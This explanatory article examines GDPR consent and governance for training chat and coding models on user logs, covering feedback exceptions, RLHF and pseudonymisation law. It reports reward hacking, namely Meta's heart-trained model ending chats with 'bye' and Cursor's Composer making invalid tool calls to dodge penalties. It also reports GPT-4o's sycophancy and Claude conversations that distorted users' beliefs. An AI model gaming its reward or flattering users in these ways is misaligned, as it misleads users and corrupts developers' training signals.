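# Consent and governance for training AI models on user interaction logs

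## What an interaction log contains and who is responsible for it

An interaction log stores a person's prompts to an AI chat or coding product, the model's replies, and the person's clicks, edits and ratings. Companies that offer these products, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and GitHub (Copilot), need much of this record to run the service, and many also use it to train later models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on their users' chats by default.

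Developers want the logs because they can learn things from real use that they can't learn from public text. GitHub reports, without giving figures, that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages after it trained on interaction data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company. The objection to using the logs is based on what users disclose in them. King and colleagues point out that a conversation can reveal far more context than a form or a search query. Users also add documents, images and voice recordings. Data protection law, consumer protection law and the companies' own terms all affect whether a company may train on this material. In Europe the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

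### One user's log

Ruth, a hypothetical user in the European Union, has a free personal account with a chatbot. She has switched off the setting that lets the company train on her conversations. She writes that her brother takes lithium for bipolar disorder, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a bad back, and requests a draft message to his doctor. The draft gets his dose wrong and sounds alarmed, so she corrects it in the chat and presses thumbs down. Later sections examine whether her log is personal data, on what basis the company may use it, what she agreed to, and how long it lasts.

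The log of those few minutes holds more than the conversation. It can include the draft before and after her edits, the thumbs down, and the time of each step. If she had pressed the button for a new answer, the log could show both answers and her request for the second. If she had attached a photograph of the prescription, the log would include that too. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers prompts and uploaded files, the features a person uses and the actions she takes, her feedback on replies, dates and times of access, and details of her device and internet address. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also covers material from other apps the user has connected and the "thinking steps" the model produces before it replies.

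Whether the company sees an edit depends on where the user makes it. Had Ruth pasted the draft into her email program and fixed the dose there, the chatbot company would have had no record of the correction. A coding assistant sits inside the program where people do their work, so it can follow a suggestion further. GitHub published a list of what it may collect when it announced that, from April 24, 2026, it would train on the data of individual Copilot users who do not opt out:

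- suggestions that the programmer accepted or changed
- what she sent to Copilot, including snippets of code
- the code around her cursor
- her comments and documentation
- file names, the layout of the repository (the project's store of code) and how she moves around in it
- her use of Copilot's chat and its inline suggestions
- her thumbs up and thumbs down

Only the last item is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose. Accepting or changing a suggestion is implicit feedback, behaviour that a developer reads as a judgement. Developers care about implicit feedback because users rarely give the explicit kind, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. The user's next message can also serve as implicit feedback, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for learning from it.

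GitHub excludes the contents of private repositories "at rest" from training, and it says it chose the words "at rest" deliberately. When a programmer uses Copilot on private code, Copilot has to read some of that code to make a suggestion. The code it reads becomes interaction data, which GitHub may use for training unless the programmer has opted out.

### How a chat model learns which replies to prefer

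A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its information about lithium, but the model does not yet behave like a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models of the same size continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only gone through pretraining, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

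That further training begins with examples of questions and good answers, which teach the model the form of a reply. The developer then collects preferences by asking people to compare several replies to one prompt and choose the best. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a reply is, and then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Imitating an example pushes the model towards one particular text, a word or part of a word at a time, whereas a preference, as Lambert explains, applies to the whole reply and also marks what to avoid. Developers now add training on tasks where a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a message to a doctor strikes the right tone, so they still need human judgements like the one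 in Ruth's log.

Preferences affect a model differently from additional training text because they help set the training objective. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLHF as converting noisy human choices into a utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable a reply is, which then guides the rest of the training. If thousands of users press thumbs down whenever a reply tells them to check with a pharmacist, a model trained on those ratings might warn people less, even with the same information about lithium as before.

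How deeply this training changes a model is debatable. Lambert describes preference training as mostly changing style, with a smaller gain in ability. But style can matter (a warning about a drug is partly style), and chat data can change conduct well outside chat. Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of transcripts in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. In a quite different test, where the model itself faced such dilemmas while operating software tools on its own, its rate of misconduct fell to zero. Those transcripts were not customers' logs, so the result is evidence about the effect of chat data in general, not about thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes errors in knowledge from errors in objectives when it says that training may leave a model with "mistaken beliefs or flawed values".

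### Four uses of the same log

Ruth's question has to reach the company's servers for her to get an answer. What the company does with it afterwards is a separate matter, and the possible uses are easy to confuse with one another.

To answer her, the system feeds her prompt and the earlier messages in the conversation into the model. Producing the draft does not change the model.

Personal memory looks more like learning. The product may store a note that Ruth's brother takes lithium and give that note to the model when she returns next month. The chatbot can then mention her brother unprompted even if the company never trained on her chat, though she could reasonably conclude that it had. The note is tied to her account, so it doesn't improve the answers other users get about lithium.

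Safety review means checking conversations for abuse, fraud, security problems or danger to somebody. Software can do some of this, and people do some too. A question about lithium and painkillers might prompt a check, since a lithium overdose is dangerous. Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers help protect the service and the public even when users have turned off the setting that saves their activity.

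Ruth's log affects how the product answers strangers only in the fourth use, training a shared model. The company puts the conversation, or her judgement of it, into a dataset and adjusts the model that everyone uses. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises steps to reduce the personal information in such datasets before training, but does not promise to remove all of it.

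Safety review and training overlap in practice. Google counts "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among its protective uses of Gemini data. A safety classifier is also a model that learns from examples, though it sorts messages instead of writing them. A user who refuses training has usually refused only the fourth use, so her refusal may cover less than she meant by "training."

### Controllers, processors and legal bases

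The GDPR imposes duties for all four uses if the log is personal data. Article 4, in *Chapter I General provisions*, defines personal data in substance as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That definition stands for now, though the European Commission has proposed narrowing it in its Digital Omnibus reform package. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

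Most of the duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Employees do not count as separate parties because, as the European Commission explains, when they handle data at work they are carrying out their employer's tasks as controller. If Ruth's chatbot is ChatGPT, the controller of her data is OpenAI Ireland Limited, which OpenAI names as controller for users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). An outside firm that stores her chat on OpenAI's instructions is a processor.

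The same company can hold either role, depending on the customer. Suppose Ruth were a nurse and had asked about a patient through her hospital's ChatGPT Enterprise account. The hospital would normally be the controller and OpenAI its processor, and the customer agreement would govern the content instead of OpenAI's privacy policy. If OpenAI then trained its general model on the hospital's chats, it would be using them for its own purpose and would become a controller for that purpose. This is part of the background to the enterprise exclusion, the contractual default at both GitHub and OpenAI that keeps business customers' data out of training.

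Responsibility is harder to assign when companies in the same corporate group share data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* widened the purposes for which GitHub shares personal data with affiliates, including Microsoft, so that they can also use it to develop AI. GitHub says that a user's opt-out still applies when the data is shared. Under the GDPR, two companies that decide the purposes and means of processing together are joint controllers, while an affiliate that chooses its own purposes is a separate controller. Which company a programmer should contact to object depends on this distinction.

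A controller also needs a legal basis, a ground the GDPR recognizes for using personal data. The three most common for chatbots are contract, consent and legitimate interest. Contract covers what is necessary to deliver the service the user asked for. Consent must be free, specific and informed, and given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Legitimate interest allows processing without consent if it is necessary for an interest that the person's rights do not override. The controller must have a legal basis for each use of the log.

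| Use of Ruth's log | Basis that OpenAI gives | Basis that Google gives |
|---|---|---|
| Answering her | Contract | Contract |
| Personal memory | Contract or legitimate interest, depending on the feature | Consent for the Memory feature; legitimate interest for other customisation |
| Safety review | Legal obligation where one exists, otherwise mainly legitimate interest | Mainly legitimate interest |
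| Training a shared model | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest; consent for audio and live recordings |

Both companies rely on legitimate interest to train on typed chats, and GitHub does the same for users in the European Economic Area and the UK. Because Google makes an exception for recordings, its legal basis oddly depends on whether Ruth types or speaks her question. Google can rely on its own interest in better models to train on the typed version, but it asks for her consent before training on a recording. She can later withdraw that consent, whereas she has a right to object to training based on legitimate interest.

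### Opt-in and opt-out

Under an opt-in policy, a company trains on a user's data only if she agrees first, while an opt-out policy lets it do so unless she refuses. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Claude moved from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic had trained on chats only if users switched the setting on, but new terms taking effect on September 25, 2025 allowed training unless they switched it off.

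Failing to opt out is not consent under the GDPR, despite the phrase "opt-out consent" in Wheeler's title, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative action. A company that wants an opt-out regime in Europe therefore needs another legal basis, which partly explains why legitimate interest appears so often in the table.

Ruth opted out of training. But OpenAI warns users who have opted out that if they rate a reply, the company may train on the entire conversation that goes with the rating. Such a term is a feedback exception. Where one applies, Ruth's thumbs down on a bad draft also makes her brother's diagnosis, his lithium and his bad back available for training.

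## How clicks, edits and ratings become a training signal

A feedback exception covers the whole conversation because a rating alone is of little use for training. Ruth's thumbs down records only that she disliked something, so the company also needs the reply she disliked and the messages before it.

A company can use bare counts of ratings to choose between two finished versions of a model. In an A/B test, it gives each version to a different random group of users and sees which gets more thumbs up. But a developer can't tell from the counts which words to change.

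Developers and academic researchers have published several ways to train models on what users do. Meta used heart reactions, a group of academics used the user's next message, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, used what programmers did with the code its models suggested. All three got measurable gains, but at Meta and Cursor, training also produced behaviour that raised the score without helping users.

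### Heart reactions at Meta

People who chat with Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama model to write replies that get more hearts. They class hearts as implicit feedback, although a heart is as explicit as Ruth's thumbs down.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were correlated with return visits. They compared new users' ratings on their first day with whether those users were still active in their second week. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying active were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These correlations may not be causal, because someone who already likes the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.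 Choosing hearts for this reason also built a commercial goal, user retention, into the training signal, and people can return to a chatbot even if it gives them wrong answers.

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart. To give the reward model enough hearts to learn from, Han and colleagues built a dataset of 1 million examples in which they raised the share with hearts to 10%. Each example held up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's last prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The 0 label is crude because it would cover both a thumbs down and the silence of a happy user.

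Han and colleagues' reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. It learns from single replies in unrelated conversations instead of the usual comparisons between replies. To test how this affects accuracy, they took a public dataset of comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair and trained on the rest. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate at picking the reply people preferred. So a developer can use ordinary logs, where each user sees one reply, without losing much accuracy.

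Across ten earlier versions of the chat model, the average P[Love] score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, and a score can stop tracking its target once a developer trains a model to raise that score.

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each prompt, the model generated four replies, a reward model selected the best one, and training moved the Llama model towards it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Besides P[Love], they used two reward models trained on expert annotations, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The prompts for P[Love] came from real users, so users' text entered the process a second time. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] varied.

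| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

For the live test, Meta gave each version to a random group of users (whether they had agreed to this is a separate question), and each version answered at least a million prompts. The gains were small in absolute terms. Users gave about 1,000 hearts per million prompts at baseline, 1,097 with a weight of 0.1 and 1,280 with a weight of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

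However, the helpfulness score fell by a little under 5% with the smaller weight and by 16% with the larger one. Safety violations on prompts designed to provoke them rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. Han and colleagues write that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too favorable a description given the 16% fall in helpfulness.

Part of the tension with safety arose because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so P[Love] sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, and Meta relied on the safety reward model to counteract the problem. P[Love] also did poorly at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. A warm draft to the doctor with the wrong lithium dose might well have scored higher than a dry one with the right dose.

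The clearest failure was reward hacking, in which training raises the score through behaviour the developer never wanted. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the most weight on hearts began to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and Ruth's draft needed a follow-up question about her brother's dose.

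Another Meta team relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, send a heart, leave a thumb rating or write a comment. It kept only the predictions for continuing the chat and for thumbs up, and used them only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, because users' behaviour stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

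Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, which was the team's stated goal. The exception, version 12, lowered engagement per active user by 2.9% in the live test and overused emoji. The reward model scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard to raise the reward model's scores, and afterwards they treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

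### Learning from the user's next message

Most people never add a heart reaction to a reply, but many write back when an answer is wrong, often explaining the problem. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that uses these messages and needs no ratings or reward model. The developer gives the model the user's next message as a hint and measures how it changes the probabilities of the words in the model's previous reply.

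The procedure takes the conversation so far (x), the reply (y) and the user's next message (o). A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, given the text before it. The developer computes the probability of each token in the reply twice, once from the conversation alone and once with the next message added to the prompt. The training signal for token i is the logarithm of the ratio:

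$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here π is the model's probability, and y with subscript "<i" is the part of the reply before token i. If the hint makes a token more likely, the signal is positive, and training makes the model more likely to write that token in similar conversations without the hint. If the hint makes the token less likely, the signal is negative, and training makes the model less likely to write it. For example, if a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.03 once the model has the hint, the ratio is 0.05 and its natural logarithm is about −3, which is a strong negative signal. If the user changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the signal is close to zero and the model barely changes.

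In one illustration, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies YES and adds that water is wet, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." When the model is given this complaint as a hint, it assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training can make those words specifically less likely. A thumbs down would have applied to the whole reply, including the correct YES.

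Ruth's case is harder. Her next message gives the correct dose, so the wrong number becomes unlikely and training would lower its probability. But the correct dose applies only to her brother. Other users would benefit if the model left the dose blank or asked about it. The method adjusts the probability of words the model did write, so it isn't obvious that training would teach the model to do either.

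The researchers tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot whose users shared their logs in return for access. They started with about 20,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, which left 14,000 for training. These yielded around 50,000 examples, each with at most the last five messages of context. The table shows scores before and after training for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model. The last column shows scores after training on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from all of WildChat.

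| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, unselected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
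| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The larger model improved on all five tests. The smaller one gained more than eight points on general requests but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 in maths and coding. Two versions of another open model, Olmo3-7B, gained less than two points on any test.

With unselected conversations, the gains shrank by roughly half or more, and performance on maths and coding got slightly worse. This matters for data governance because a developer who wants good examples has to collect and sift far more conversations than they train on. The selected subset is only about 3% of WildChat.

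The researchers also checked whether the model was just copying the replies in the logs. When they trained the smaller model to imitate those replies, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The replies came from older OpenAI models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The useful information was evidently in the users' reactions, but the researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model into breaking its rules.

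### Cursor's training on coding sessions

A code editor gives a cleaner signal than a chat because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's Tab feature handles more than 400 million requests a day and suggests code that the programmer can accept with one key. In a simplified version of their reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore scores best by showing nothing when p is below 25%.

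The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of coding, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) and gained mainly by seeing fewer bad ones.

This kind of training needs on-policy data, which is data produced by the version of the model being trained. The method estimates how the average reward would change if the current model became slightly more or less likely to make each suggestion, and the estimate is valid only for suggestions that the current model made. After each update, the suggestions already in the log come from an outdated version. Cursor therefore released a new version and collected users' responses to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

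Cursor also applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version's work, over billions of tokens.
2. Software converts those responses into rewards.
3. Cursor adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
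4. Automated tests check that the new version hasn't become worse at anything important.
5. Cursor releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so the two smaller changes are hard to judge.

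Live training also supplements a larger training process. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Companies add live users because they can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer's behavior.

Composer learned to exploit flaws in its reward during training. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it would probably have failed, and it started doing so. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, so it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions until Cursor changed the reward. At Meta, training on hearts made the model ask fewer questions. Neither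 company's reward depended on whether the user needed the question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will complain, but only if the reward captures what users want. Meta's experiment casts doubt on whether it usually does, since people gave more hearts to a model that was less helpful by Meta's own measure. Programmers can at least run the code, but Ruth has no easy way to test a claim about lithium, so her rating mostly reflects how the answer reads.

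### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies.

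Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and started to withdraw it three days later. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down, the same ratings that had probably helped to cause it.

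In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. The company also called its explanation an early assessment.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that people rate some harmful conversations highly. The study used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a chat might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them, and in others it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.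 But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe signs of distortion got a thumbs up more often than the baseline.

People who press the button may differ from those who don't, so this doesn't show that users in general prefer such replies. But it shows a weakness of quick ratings, because a user who presses thumbs up straight away can't know whether she will regret the advice. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages Claude drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". Ruth could make a similar mistake by approving a reply that says ibuprofen is fine, when it can raise lithium to a harmful level.

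Leaving out users' ratings wouldn't fully solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it too sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for distortion.

### How noisy user feedback is

Ratings are scarce as well as biased. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 people used a coding assistant, Cider Chat. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers instead looked at the tone of users' messages, such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", and found a signal in far more conversations.

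Written reactions are common but hard to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, little of it praise. A developer with millions of conversations needs software to find such messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the messages containing feedback when it read whole conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models would presumably do better.

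Praise can also be a poor training signal. In one of the two datasets Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, attempts to get the model past its safety rules, and users praised the model for complying.

Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite replies in response to users' complaints, and trained smaller models on the results. With WildChat data, this raised Vicuna-7B's score from 6.09 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lowered it from 26.0 to 23.4 on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. The stronger model also answered randomly chosen prompts without seeing any feedback, and training on those answers raised the WildBench score to 28.7, so the earlier drop on that test came from using the complaints.

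Careful labelling can remove some of the noise. *WildReward* (2026) sorts the reactions of WildChat users into five levels of satisfaction and treats unclear ones as neutral. Users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a request. Correcting the labels in these cases, though few, made the resulting reward model noticeably better on safety tests. The researchers also reclassified about 12,310 neutral reactions as positive because a relevant follow-up question can signal interest. This is a judgement call, since people also ask follow-up questions when the first answer was incomplete.

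Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback looks useless partly because researchers measure its effect badly. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting a condition that made a database command safe, and asked models to repair the answers with and without simulated feedback. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without. With complaints from real conversations, it resolved 53% of the problems, compared with 26% without them. A large model resolved 89% with the complaints and 70% without.

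They then asked another strong model to judge which repaired answer was better. In the cases from real conversations where only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, the judge chose that answer 54% of the time when the small model had written it and only 34% of the time when the large one had. Liu and colleagues used a language model as the judge for both of their benchmarks, so their disappointing results may partly be due to the judge.

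The rebuttal has weak points too. On real conversations, the automated check of whether an answer had solved the problem agreed poorly with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to. Improving the answers that other people get is harder, and many complaints are no use for that. A model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were personal, such as that of a user who got a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan. Ruth's correction of the dose was also personal.

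### What data each method needs

All of the training methods need the text of the interaction. Meta's reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input for each example. Self-distillation (the method that learns from follow-up messages) needs the user's next message as well as the reply, and Cursor's models need the code they were working on. A company that kept only the clicks could still run A/B tests, but it couldn't train models in any of these ways.

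Fresh data matter most for Cursor because its method mathematically depends on them, but old logs lose value for other developers too. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, point out that a logged reaction applies only to the answer the user saw. If the model now answers differently, nobody knows how that user would have reacted. Using logs from a sales assistant at ByteDance, they predicted with more than 75% accuracy whether a user would accept a logged answer, compared with 50% for guessing. They warn that this accuracy may not hold for new kinds of answers.

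Nie and colleagues measured how quickly such data become outdated. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 was right 72.5% of the time on that month's comparisons but 55.8% of the time on November's. They also trained the same chat model on two sets of prompts, and the set from conversations with the latest version led to 10.6% more engagement per active user than the set from conversations with earlier versions. The WildChat results are a partial exception, since replies from much older models still produced gains.

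How long a company must store the logs depends mainly on how rare the signal is. Meta's dataset contained 100,000 hearts, which at a rate of 0.1% would take about 100 million messages to collect. A service with a million messages a day would need 100 days, or longer if many users opted out. Cursor can in principle delete a session after using it to update the model, though it may want to keep some sessions to investigate reward hacking. A developer that wants to reward long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do, has to link what users saw with what they do weeks or months later, so it must keep logs longer than it would to train on a thumbs up.

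| Method | Does it need the text? | Does it need fresh data? | Does it need long storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from hearts (Meta) | Yes, up to ten turns per example, plus users' prompts to train the chat model | Preferably | Until there are enough hearts: possibly months for a small service |
| Self-distillation from follow-up messages | Yes: the conversation, the reply and the next message | Preferably, but old logs from other models also worked | No, if the developer updates the model soon after the next message |
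| Accepted and rejected suggestions (Cursor Tab) | Yes: the code and the suggestion | Yes, from the current version, within about two hours | No |
| Live training on coding sessions (Cursor Composer) | Yes: the session and the user's response | Yes, from the current version or very nearly, within about five hours | No |
| A/B test of finished versions, without training | No, counts are enough | Yes | No |

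## When logs and the models trained on them are personal data

All the training methods described so far need the text of users' conversations, and the GDPR applies to that text for as long as it is personal data. If a company anonymised its logs, it would not need a legal basis to train on them and users would have no right to object, although the GDPR would still cover the anonymisation itself. Removing names is rarely enough to make a chat anonymous. Whether a model trained on chats is anonymous depends on what information people can extract from it, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

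### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

The GDPR's definition of personal data covers "any information" relating to an identifiable person, so a judgement about a chatbot's reply can qualify just as a medical fact can. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), describes personal opinions as "necessarily closely linked" to the people who hold them. A thumbs down expresses an opinion, so Ruth's rating presumably relates to her. Her message about lithium also relates to her brother, though he has never used the chatbot.

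A person is identifiable if the controller or another person could work out who they are using "means reasonably likely to be used". Under EU case law, a means does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because the law forbids using it or because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

Pseudonymised data cannot be attributed to a specific person without additional information, which the controller must keep separately and protect. For example, a company pseudonymises a chat if it replaces the user's name and email address with "user 48213" and keeps the list matching users to numbers in another database. Data are anonymous if they never related to an identifiable person, or if the controller has changed them so that nobody can reasonably identify the person.

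The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings national data protection authorities together to apply the GDPR consistently. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) repeats three checks that European regulators adopted in 2014 for supposedly anonymous datasets. The checks are whether anyone can single out a person in the dataset, link records about the same person, or infer information about someone. If none of these is possible, the data may count as anonymous. Otherwise, the controller has to study the risk of identification more thoroughly.

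| Item | Status for the chatbot company | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total thumbs down for a model in one day | Anonymous if the total covers many users | Nobody can single out a user |
| Ruth's thumbs down, stored with her account number | Personal | The company can look up the account |
| Ruth's chat without her name, still linked to her account | Personal and pseudonymised | The company holds the link |
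| Ruth's chat without her name or any link to her account | Personal if the text still identifies her or her brother | Other people may recognise the details |
| Reward model trained on the chat | Possibly anonymous | It gives out scores, not text, but its weights may retain some of the text |
| Final chat model | Probably not anonymous | People may be able to extract personal data from it |

Even a count can be personal data if it is small enough. If only one nurse at a clinic used the chatbot on Sunday, "one thumbs down from the clinic on Sunday" is information about her. The company also processes personal data when it adds up individual ratings, so the GDPR covers that step even if the total is anonymous.

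### Data that the recipient cannot trace

Pseudonymised data can be personal data for the organisation that sends them but not for the one that receives them. The leading case followed the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and invited them to comment. It sent some of the comments in pseudonymised form to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision.

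In September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside that ruling and sent the case back to the General Court (official notice of *EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way the GDPR does.

The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data are always personal data because somebody holds the key. In the full judgment, which the legal research service Lexploria republishes, it held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB, which could match them to their authors, but might not be for Deloitte. That would require Deloitte to be unable to undo the pseudonymisation while handling the comments, and unable to identify the authors by other means, such as cross-checking the comments against other information.

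The EDPB, which intervened in the case, had warned that this approach would let organisations share, publish or export pseudonymised data without restriction. The Court answered that the data become personal again if the recipient passes them to someone who can reasonably identify the people concerned. It also pointed out that some duties make no sense for a company that can't identify anyone, such as Deloitte, which had no way of finding the authors it would have had to inform.

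The SRB still had to inform them, because the Court assessed that duty from the SRB's point of view when the SRB collected the comments. It didn't matter whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte. A chatbot company that plans to give pseudonymised chats to an outside laboratory would similarly have to tell its users about such recipients when it collects the chats.

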